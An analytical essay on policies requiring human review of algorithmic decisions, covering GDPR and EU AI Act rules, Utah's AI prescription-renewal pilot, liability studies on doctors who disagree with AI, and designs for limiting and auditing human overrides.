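Lawmakers often respond to the risk of automated mistakes by requiring a person to review the decisions. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 documents that call for this in government, including laws, official guidance and court rulings, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He sorted them into three groups:

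- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Ten of these concern risk scores used in criminal justice or child protection.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, since a person who approves everything without looking is not much of a safeguard.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The best-known law in the first group is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When the law allows a fully automated decision, the person affected can usually ask for a human to reconsider it.

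A literal reading of Article 22 would let a company get around it by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection regulators therefore advised in 2018 that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and Britain's regulator gave similar advice in 2020. Green points out that none of the documents he reviewed defines "meaningful" precisely. But under these documents, the reviewer must generally have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output.

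Both regulators also warn that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions may count as solely automated. The rate of agreement is a poor test, since reviewers may agree with an algorithm because it is right. Suppose an algorithm gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a company expects its reviewer to overrule 100 of them to prove that she is checking. Even if she corrected all 50 errors, she would also have to overturn 50 right decisions, so the total would still be 950, and if she missed any errors, it would fall.

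In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola recommends a better approach, which is to test whether reviewers can still detect a model's failures after using it repeatedly. A reviewer could pass this test while agreeing with an accurate model 97% of the time, but would fail by overruling it at random.

### The EU AI Act

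The EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what a reviewer must be able to do. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the reviewer can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
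- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use such a system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them enough support.

Article 14 covers the risk that people trust a system too much, but not the risk that they trust it too little, and it doesn't mention overconfidence, algorithm aversion or wrong overrides. A company could address the one bias the article names by training reviewers to be so suspicious that they made decisions worse. The wording about properly understanding a system's capacities could support a more balanced approach, since a reviewer with that understanding should know how accurate the system is. Article 26 makes organisations keep the system's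 automatic logs for at least six months, which could help them study overrides, but neither article requires them to find out whether the overrides were right.

A company that banned overrides of a high-risk system would have trouble complying with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. But it could probably ask for a written reason or a colleague's approval for an override, because the reviewer's powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate" and Article 26 lets organisations arrange their own resources for oversight.

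Article 14 makes it harder to accept than to reject the output of systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them confirms 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones, and their errors are independent, together they will confirm 81% of true matches and only 4% of false ones. In practice, two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes. Losing some true matches is worthwhile if a false one could get an innocent person arrested. Police and border agencies don't have to follow the rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

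None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act in July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. It is therefore too early to know how Article 14 will change the way people override these systems.

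### Green's case against human oversight

Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. He cites London police officers who judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. American judges do regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people who would be released if the judges followed the scores.

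Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. People can therefore sometimes oversee algorithms, but they seem to do it best when the algorithm is weak. Green argues that a government should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs so much correcting.

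Green also thinks that human oversight gives people a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court can't defend it by saying it made no difference.

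Oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but their superiors had decided to use the system.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in a written report before they use it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection and doesn't violate fundamental rights, and explain how much the decision depends on individual discretion. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone, and Green notes that too much human involvement might make such decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the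 algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases people would decide, and the agency could add the algorithm only if tests showed that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

The best part of this proposal is that agencies would have to test people and the algorithm together before relying on them. None of the policies Green reviewed requires this. He suggests starting with laboratory tests on members of the public, then testing practitioners. But such tests could easily leave out private information, like the phone call an Allegheny worker has just heard, and so underestimate how well people will do at work.

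His default also lets an agency keep relying on its staff without proving that they decide well, even though the agency must prove that an algorithm helps before adding one. Pennsylvania's parole interviewers, for example, could have carried on as before even though the ratings they gave were nearly useless.

### Explanation, appeal and responsibility

The best reply to Green is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want a person to explain the decision, a way to challenge it, and someone to answer for it if it was wrong. These are good reasons to involve people, but only some require the power to override the decision.

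Explaining a decision requires access to the facts and the rule behind it. Under Robodebt, an official with no power to cancel a debt could have told a student that she owed money because the system had averaged her yearly income. The explanation would have shown her the error in the calculation, but she would still have needed someone who could correct it.

An appeal therefore requires a power to override. But the person who hears it need not be the one who handles every case, and she can require evidence before changing anything. Appeals are also a good way to find the decisions worth changing, because the person affected often has facts that the algorithm lacks, such as old payslips. Green objects that people must request this kind of review after the harm has happened, and that many don't know how or can't afford to. Appeals also mostly correct errors that hurt the person affected, since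 hardly anyone complains about a benefit they shouldn't have received. They are still the strongest reason to let somebody reverse an algorithm's decision, even where front-line staff can't.

A law that holds a reviewer responsible for a decision must let her override it, because it would be unfair to blame her for something she couldn't change. But the law could instead place responsibility on the managers who chose the algorithm, set its cut-off and decided how long each review should take. The power to override also doesn't necessarily make a reviewer responsible in any useful sense. Spatola warns that someone can be formally accountable while relying heavily on the machine, especially under time pressure. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each file may be free to override every decision and still have no real chance of finding the mistakes.

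### Who may renew a prescription

Some rules require a qualified person to make the decision, whatever an algorithm recommends. In the United States, state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Utah has waived this requirement so that an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions in a pilot that started in January 2026.

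*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot that covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The AI asks patients about their medical history, checks that they have a valid prescription, and passes difficult requests to a doctor. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. In the first phase, a doctor must approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second phase, according to Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the next 1,000 patients only after they go to the pharmacy. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor.

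The plan is to let AI act alone in routine cases. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. In a March letter, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the pilot because automatic renewals could miss side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor approves everything in the first phase, which doesn't answer the objection to later phases. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah has since expanded the experiment to AI from three other companies.

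The first phase also provides some evidence about the effects of doctors' overrides. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctors therefore blocked six or seven renewals for every 100 requests. Without review, those patients would have received their drugs, which would have been bad if the doctors were right and good if they were too cautious. The agreement rate can't show which, because it measures the AI against the doctors' own decisions.

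The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that none of the disagreements reported in roughly the first three months carried more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but Doctronic produced the analysis, and the reviewing doctors work for the company. The state has now begun an independent review.

If the doctors do step back, patients may find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. The health law scholar Michelle Mello is concerned that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

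### Blame for disagreeing with AI

When a doctor has the final say, a patient can sue her for using it badly. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), describes research suggesting that she is more likely to lose if she disagreed with an AI. The main study is *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., NEJM AI, 2025).

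They asked members of the public to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Different participants read different versions of the case. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share who sided with the patient:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 64% |
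| The AI also missed it | 50% | 65% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had disagreed with her, but the AI's agreement gave her no clear protection. The harsher judgment is partly reasonable, because the AI's warning gave her a reason to look again. But the jurors saw only a case where the AI was right, and none of the false alarms that radiologists correctly dismiss, which don't lead to lawsuits. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

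#### The same treatment with different advice

People may blame a doctor for disagreeing with an AI even when nobody has shown that the AI's advice was better. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an American experiment from 2021. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

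All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice than to accept it when the AI recommended the standard dose. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting about the same. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives the patient nonstandard care, so the first result combines two possible reasons for blame. Comparing patients who received the same dose separates them:

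| Who rated it, and the dose given | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults, nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors, nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

American adults rated the same treatment 0.42 points lower when the doctor had gone against the AI. The German results were less consistent. Doctors' ratings differed significantly only for the nonstandard dose, and other adults' ratings only for the standard dose. All the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so people generally found even the overrides fairly reasonable.

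#### How liability could change overrides

Neither experiment measured what doctors do. Participants read short descriptions, while real jurors would hear witnesses and argue with one another, and few real cases exist for comparison. But Bernstein worries that doctors will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary tests. Suppose an AI warns of a brain bleed in 100 patients, and a radiologist is 95% sure that each warning is a false alarm. If she dismisses them all, is right about 95, and is sued by the other five patients, the jurors' verdicts in the experiment suggest that she would lose three or four cases, compared with about three without the AI. She could avoid those losses by ordering another scan for all 100 patients, with little burden on herself, although 95 of them wouldn't need one.

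Fear of liability discourages doctors from dismissing the AI's warnings, whether or not they are right, but does little to stop them adding unnecessary warnings of their own. A radiologist who orders another scan after the AI has found nothing is also departing from its output, but she is unlikely to be sued for being too careful. Bail judges face a similar pressure towards detention.

Hospitals may be able to reduce the risk of blame by having radiologists read scans twice. In a later experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 53% held the radiologist liable when she had read the scan twice. Nearly 75% did when she had read it only once, after the AI flagged it, according to *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026). A second reading may also catch some mistakes, but the experiment measured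 only blame, so a hospital could adopt the practice to protect itself without making diagnoses more accurate.

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The effect on overrides would depend on whom the law protects. If it protects clinicians who follow bad AI advice but not those who reject the AI's advice for good reasons, clinicians will have even more reason to accept whatever the AI recommends.

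## Ways of limiting overrides and how they perform

Even where the law makes it hard to ban overrides, an organisation can limit who may override a model, how often, in which cases, for what reasons, or how far they may change its output. A limit is worthwhile if the overrides it blocks would have done more harm than good overall.

### Small adjustments

When an algorithm's output is a number, an organisation can cap how far a person changes it. If a planner can change a sales forecast by at most 10 units, she can add at most 10 units to its error, however confident she is.

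Dietvorst and colleagues tested caps on adjustments by asking people to predict real high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants knew that a statistical model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second experiment, almost as many people chose the model with a cap of 2 percentiles as with a cap of 10 (68% and 71%), while 47% chose it when they couldn't adjust its forecasts.

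In a third experiment, people tried one method and then chose a method for another ten forecasts.

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so those who chose different methods may have differed in other ways. But people were randomly offered either capped or unlimited adjustments, and those offered capped adjustments made smaller errors.

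The cap prevented most of the damage from adjustments, but the adjusted forecasts weren't clearly more accurate than the model's own. The main benefit was that people accepted the model. An employer who can require staff to use it has less to gain from allowing adjustments. However, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and the cap didn't reduce their satisfaction.

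A cap can also block useful changes. In the supply-chain companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm, so a tight cap would have allowed the harmful changes and blocked the useful ones. Those companies might have done better with a minimum that required planners to change a forecast by at least 20% or leave it alone. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may reduce accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

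An organisation can limit choices between actions in a similar way. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which a wildfire spreads across a map and the player puts out one burning square at a time. An AI scored every burning square, and players could choose only squares that scored close to the best one. With the best definition of "close", they did about 30% better than people who could choose any burning square and 2.3% better than the AI alone.

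This is one of the few clear cases of people improving on an AI that was much better than they were. However, the researchers chose the best setting after trying many, and a setting chosen this way usually looks slightly better than it is. The AI also saw everything the players saw. If a person knows a decisive fact that the AI doesn't, the AI may rank the right action last and leave it off the list.

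### A limited number of overrides

A cap on overrides is meant to stop people from using them on weak hunches. A reviewer who can override only five cases a month has a reason to save her overrides for the cases that matter most. But if she chooses no better than before, halving the number of overrides only halves the harm they do. Under a cap, her overrides will do more good than harm only if she can tell her good reasons for overriding from her bad ones.

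Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed period. Their example is a caseworker who assigns scarce housing. The default rule gives each place to the most vulnerable household, but sometimes another household would benefit more. The caseworker should override the rule only when the gain now is greater than the value of saving the override for later.

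Suppose she has one override left. Each week there is a 50% chance that overriding would gain nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain 4 points of welfare, and a 25% chance that it would gain 8. In the last week she should use it for any gain, so an override saved for that week is worth 3 points on average. With two weeks left, she should therefore use it for a gain of 4 or 8, since both exceed 3. With three weeks left, saving it is worth 4.5 points on average, because next week she can use it for a gain of 4 or 8 and otherwise save it for the last week. She should therefore use it only for a gain of 8.

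Pokharel and colleagues prove that doubling all the gains from overriding wouldn't change how often a decision-maker should override, because the value of waiting doubles too. The spread of the gains does matter. If a few cases are far more important than the rest, she should save her overrides for them, and if most gains are similar, she should use her overrides early.

The model assumes that the decision-maker knows exactly what each override would gain and that no override does harm, so it can't show whether an override budget would help someone who is overconfident. Such a person might use up their overrides on imaginary gains and have none left for a real broken-leg case. A budget would also have failed in Allegheny County, where a software fault produced many wrong scores at once.

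Pokharel and colleagues compare their theory with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern of assignments most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and more often when places had just become free. The researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing.

#### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a budget for challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026. A player challenges a human umpire's call and a camera system decides who was right, which reverses the usual roles of human and algorithm. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, each team starts with two challenges and can't challenge again after two incorrect ones. A team keeps its challenge if it succeeds.

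Major League Baseball's automated ball-strike system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season, according to The Canadian Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026). Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* covers part of the season and gives success rates of 59% for catchers, 47% for batters and 35% for pitchers, who made only 92 of the 4,452 challenges. Catchers probably have the best view of where the ball crosses the plate, so a team can raise its success rate by leaving more challenges to them.

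These rates would be less impressive for overrides of a model, because a wrong override replaces a right decision with a wrong one. A failed challenge leaves the umpire's call as it was, so a player can reasonably challenge a call that is probably right if the moment is important enough.

Teams may also have challenged too few calls. FanGraphs' *The Untapped Keg of Overturnable Pitches* (2026) suggests that the Milwaukee Brewers could have scored more by challenging more calls. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams challenged more often, and batters succeeded more often, in the playoffs than in the regular season.

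Limiting only mistaken challenges, as baseball does, is better than a fixed quota on all challenges. A sales department could do the same by not counting overrides that improved the forecast against a planner's limit. A court couldn't use this method because it often never learns whether an override was right.

### Human judgement as an input

A person can also give her own assessment before seeing the model's answer, and a rule can then combine the two. This prevents her from weighting the model's advice naively. Combining independent diagnoses from doctors and language models worked well, but those doctors had no reason to misreport their views.

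Suppose a rule gives a sales manager's estimate a weight of 0.2 and the model's a weight of 0.8. If the model predicts sales of 100 and she expects 110, an honest report moves the forecast to 102. She can move it to 110 by reporting 150. The organisation can discourage this by comparing her reports with actual sales, but only where it learns the outcome.

*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study reports from people with a stake in the result. Suppose every borrower wants the largest possible loan, and only the borrower knows whether he is a safe risk. If a fixed rule lends more to borrowers who call themselves safe, they will all claim to be safe. The lender may also learn nothing from a rule that treats all reports alike, because borrowers then have no reason to tell the truth.

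Iakovlev shows that occasional human discretion can solve this problem. Suppose a rule decides half the applications, and a loan officer decides the rest after reading the borrowers' forms. The rule gives a full loan to anyone who files form A and nothing to anyone who files form B. Borrowers will use both forms only if the officer does the opposite. She will do that only if safe borrowers file B and risky ones file A, so the forms show which borrowers are safe.

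In this simple version, the rule lends to the wrong people. But Iakovlev proves that a better rule can decide most cases accurately, while a small chance of facing the officer keeps borrowers' reports informative. Each borrower only needs to report yes or no, however much they know.

The proof excludes the case in which everyone files the same form, and real borrowers might never work out such a strange arrangement. But the proof shows that a person's discretion can be useful even if she decides no better than the model, because discretion can improve the information the model receives. Studies that compare only the accuracy of people and models leave out this benefit.

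### A minimum average score

Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, proposes letting a hiring manager choose anyone she likes as long as the average test score of the people she hires is high enough. With a minimum average of 70, she can hire someone who scored 45 but impressed her in an interview if her other two hires scored 80 and 85.

The rule targets favouritism and excessive faith in interviews. In Frankel's main model, the firm wants good workers, while the manager wants good workers whom she also happens to like. Suppose two applicants have the same test score and she prefers one by 1 point. The expected difference in their quality is

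η / (η + σ²),

where η is the variation in her ratings that reflects useful private information and σ² is the variation that reflects personal liking. If η is 1 and σ² is 3, the applicant she prefers is better by only a quarter of a point on average. If σ² falls to 1, the difference rises to half a point. The firm should therefore set a lower minimum for managers who are well informed and a higher one for those who are more biased. Frankel notes that one version of the model can also represent a manager who thinks her private information is more accurate than it is.

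A firm may not know how well informed or biased its manager is. Frankel finds conditions under which a single minimum is still the best rule. Managers who are well informed or strongly biased will then hire down to the minimum, while others will stay above it. A manager at the minimum could therefore be either well informed or biased, and the firm would need to see how her hires perform to find out which.

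The theory assumes a very large pool of applicants. In simulations with only 12 to 96 applicants, where the firm hired a third of them, the rule still achieved much of the possible benefit and did better than separate quotas for each band of scores. But the simulations don't show how real managers would respond to a minimum average. Neither do Hoffman and colleagues' results, because the firms they studied gave managers full discretion.

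The rule suits hiring because applicants already compete with one another, but it would be unfair in a bail court. A judge who released one high-risk defendant would have to offset that decision in other cases, so a person's freedom could depend on who else the police had arrested that day.

### Dividing cases between people and the model

An organisation can let the model decide some cases and send the rest to people. Suppose a model deciding 1,000 cases is right in 95% of the 700 where it is confident and in 65% of the other 300, for a total of 860. Sending the 300 uncertain cases to people raises the total to 890 if they are right in 75% of them, but lowers it to 845 if they are right in only 60%. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so the model's uncertainty alone is a poor reason to send a case to a person.

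Dividing cases this way prevents people from overriding the model where it performs well, but it can miss broken-leg cases, because the model will be just as confident when it lacks the decisive fact. Staff therefore need a way to remove such cases from the automatic group.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a less restrictive approach, in which people made the final decision but the algorithm's advice was designed around what they already knew. In an online experiment, 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. A chart showed participants how both facts related to ability. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of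 the communications applicants.

| Advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| From the algorithm that was most accurate alone | 76.2% |
| From the same algorithm, but withheld in uncertain cases | 78.8% |
| Designed for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Designed for those applicants, and withheld in uncertain cases | 80.1% |

The algorithm that was most accurate alone would have been right in 76% of cases, and people who had its advice did no better. The most successful algorithm did not take the engineers into account when calculating its recommendations, because people could already see that they should hire them. People overrode its advice in about a quarter of cases, and these overrides improved the results on average.

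The same people may therefore override badly with one algorithm and well with another. But the researchers knew exactly what private information the participants had, which a real employer wouldn't know. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest studying the decisions people make without advice and giving recommendations where those decisions tend to be wrong. Simple designs may also work better. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the last design in the table, but real participants did no better with it than with the simpler one above it.

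When a case does go to a person, an algorithm can help without recommending a decision. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study systems that pick out a few important facts about each case. They simulated a person making estimates from data on about 1,500 homes in Minnesota. Choosing up to ten facts for each home reduced the loss from errors by more than half compared with showing the same facts every time, and it also worked better than showing all the facts. This might help a reviewer with little time, but the simulated person followed a fixed rule for updating beliefs, and real reviewers may not.

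### Authority only for reviewers with a good record

About a tenth of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm. Letting only people like them override would require identifying them, which is difficult because some bad reviewers will have good records by luck.

Suppose an organisation has 100 reviewers and every kind of error does the same harm. Ten reviewers are skilled, and their overrides are right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the other 90. After each person has made 20 overrides, the organisation gives permanent authority to everyone who was right more than half the time.

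About eight of the ten skilled reviewers will pass this test. Each unskilled reviewer has only a 13% chance of passing, but there are 90 of them, so about 11 will pass too. Most of the reviewers who pass will therefore be unskilled. As a group, their future overrides will be right only 48% of the time, so the organisation would do slightly better by allowing no overrides.

Someone who was right in 12 of 20 overrides has a record of exactly 60%, but has only about a 36% chance of being one of the skilled ten. With 100 overrides each, nearly all the skilled reviewers and only one or two of the others would pass the test. But a reviewer who makes 20 overrides a year would need five years to reach 100, and by then the organisation may have replaced the model, which would make her record a poor guide.

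A better policy would be to compare each reviewer's record with the group's average and give authority to override for a limited time. The organisation should also let reviewers without that authority record when they would have overridden the algorithm. Otherwise a skilled reviewer who had an unlucky start could never demonstrate their skill.

### Written reasons and tracked outcomes

Banks have long let loan officers override credit scores and have kept records of the results. An officer makes a low-side override when she lends to someone whose score is too low, and a high-side override when she refuses someone whose score is high enough.

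Some banks use their own models to rate borrowers when working out how much capital they need. International standards from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision require these banks to identify who can approve overrides and to track the performance of overridden ratings separately. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation also requires them to analyse the results of each person's overrides. These rules do more to reveal bad overrides than Article 14 of the AI Act does.

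Requiring officers to give a written reason for each override makes them name a fact, which may stop them from acting on a vague feeling. It also makes every override more work, including correct ones. A tired officer may accept a score she knows is wrong because explaining the problem would take 20 minutes. Others will learn which phrases their managers accept and paste them into every form.

Tracking the results of overrides by reason can show which reasons are sound. Suppose officers approve 200 borrowers despite their low scores, and those scores imply that 24 will default. If only 14 do, the officers probably knew something useful. If 24 do, the officers were no better at predicting defaults than the score. When a reason such as a recent pay rise repeatedly proves reliable, the bank should add it to the model so that it also helps applicants whose officer didn't ask about it.

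High-side overrides are harder to check because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An officer who refuses too many good applicants may therefore have an excellent record on the loans she makes.

### Setting a limit in one organisation

Suppose a lender has a new model for small-business loans and wants to decide how much discretion its officers should have. It could begin by having officers decide as usual, without seeing the model's output, and recording both decisions for each loan. It should use the same version of the model throughout. Officers should also write down any fact that swayed them when they decide, because they may remember their reasons differently once they know how a loan turned out.

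After six months, the officers and the model have disagreed about 300 of 2,000 applications. The lender can ignore the other 1,700, because the decision would have been the same either way. In 180 of the disagreements, the officer made a loan that the model would have refused. Suppose one default costs as much as the profit from nine repaid loans, so a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment is above 90%. If 153 of the 180 borrowers repay and 27 default, the lender loses 90 times the profit on one repaid loan (27 × 9 − 153 = 90). Judged on accuracy alone, the officers would have been right in 153 of the 180 cases, even though the loans lost money overall.

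#### Finding the missing outcomes

In the other 120 disagreements, the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved. These refusals cost the lender 120 units of profit if all the applicants would have repaid, and saved it 1,080 if all would have defaulted. The lender can't tell from the records alone which figure is closer to the truth.

The lender can find out by making the loan anyway in a random half of these cases. If 57 of the 60 borrowers repay and three default, it gains 57 − 27 = 30 units, which suggests that the refusals were mistakes. But if the true default rate were 10%, the break-even point, the lender would still see three or fewer defaults about one time in seven. It should keep testing before it takes away the officers' power to refuse.

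Because a court can't release dangerous defendants at random to test its judges, it can instead compare strict and lenient judges who are assigned cases at random, as Angelova and colleagues did. A hospital could ask independent experts to review disagreements without telling them which answer came from the doctor. If no such test is possible, the organisation should at least calculate the best and worst cases and report the gap between them.

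#### Choosing and checking the limit

The officers' notes can help the lender decide where to allow overrides. Suppose 40 of the 180 loans that the model would have refused were approved because of a signed contract that wasn't in the model's data, and only two of those borrowers defaulted. The 38 repaid loans gained 38 units and the two defaults lost 18, a net gain of 20, while the other 140 loans lost 110. The lender could then let officers overrule a refusal only when they have seen a signed contract.

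That rule is still a guess, because two defaults in 40 could easily be luck, and anyone who sorts the loans by enough reasons will find one that looks profitable. The lender should test the rule on new applications and show officers the model's output during the test, because they decided without seeing it in the silent run and may decide differently when they do. For a fair comparison, the lender could randomly assign some applications to the model alone and others to the model with limited overrides.

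Once the limit is in force, the lender should exempt a random sample of, say, 5% of applications. An officer decides each of these before seeing the model's output, and if the two disagree, the lender chooses at random which decision takes effect. Without this sample, the lender would stop learning about the overrides it had banned and might not notice if a recession made the model's predictions worse.

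At the same rate of applications, the sample would contain about 200 cases a year, with perhaps 30 disagreements. That is probably enough to detect a collapse in the model's accuracy but not a slow decline. To detect a slow decline, the lender would have to sample more cases and so let more decisions go against what it currently believes is the better judgement.
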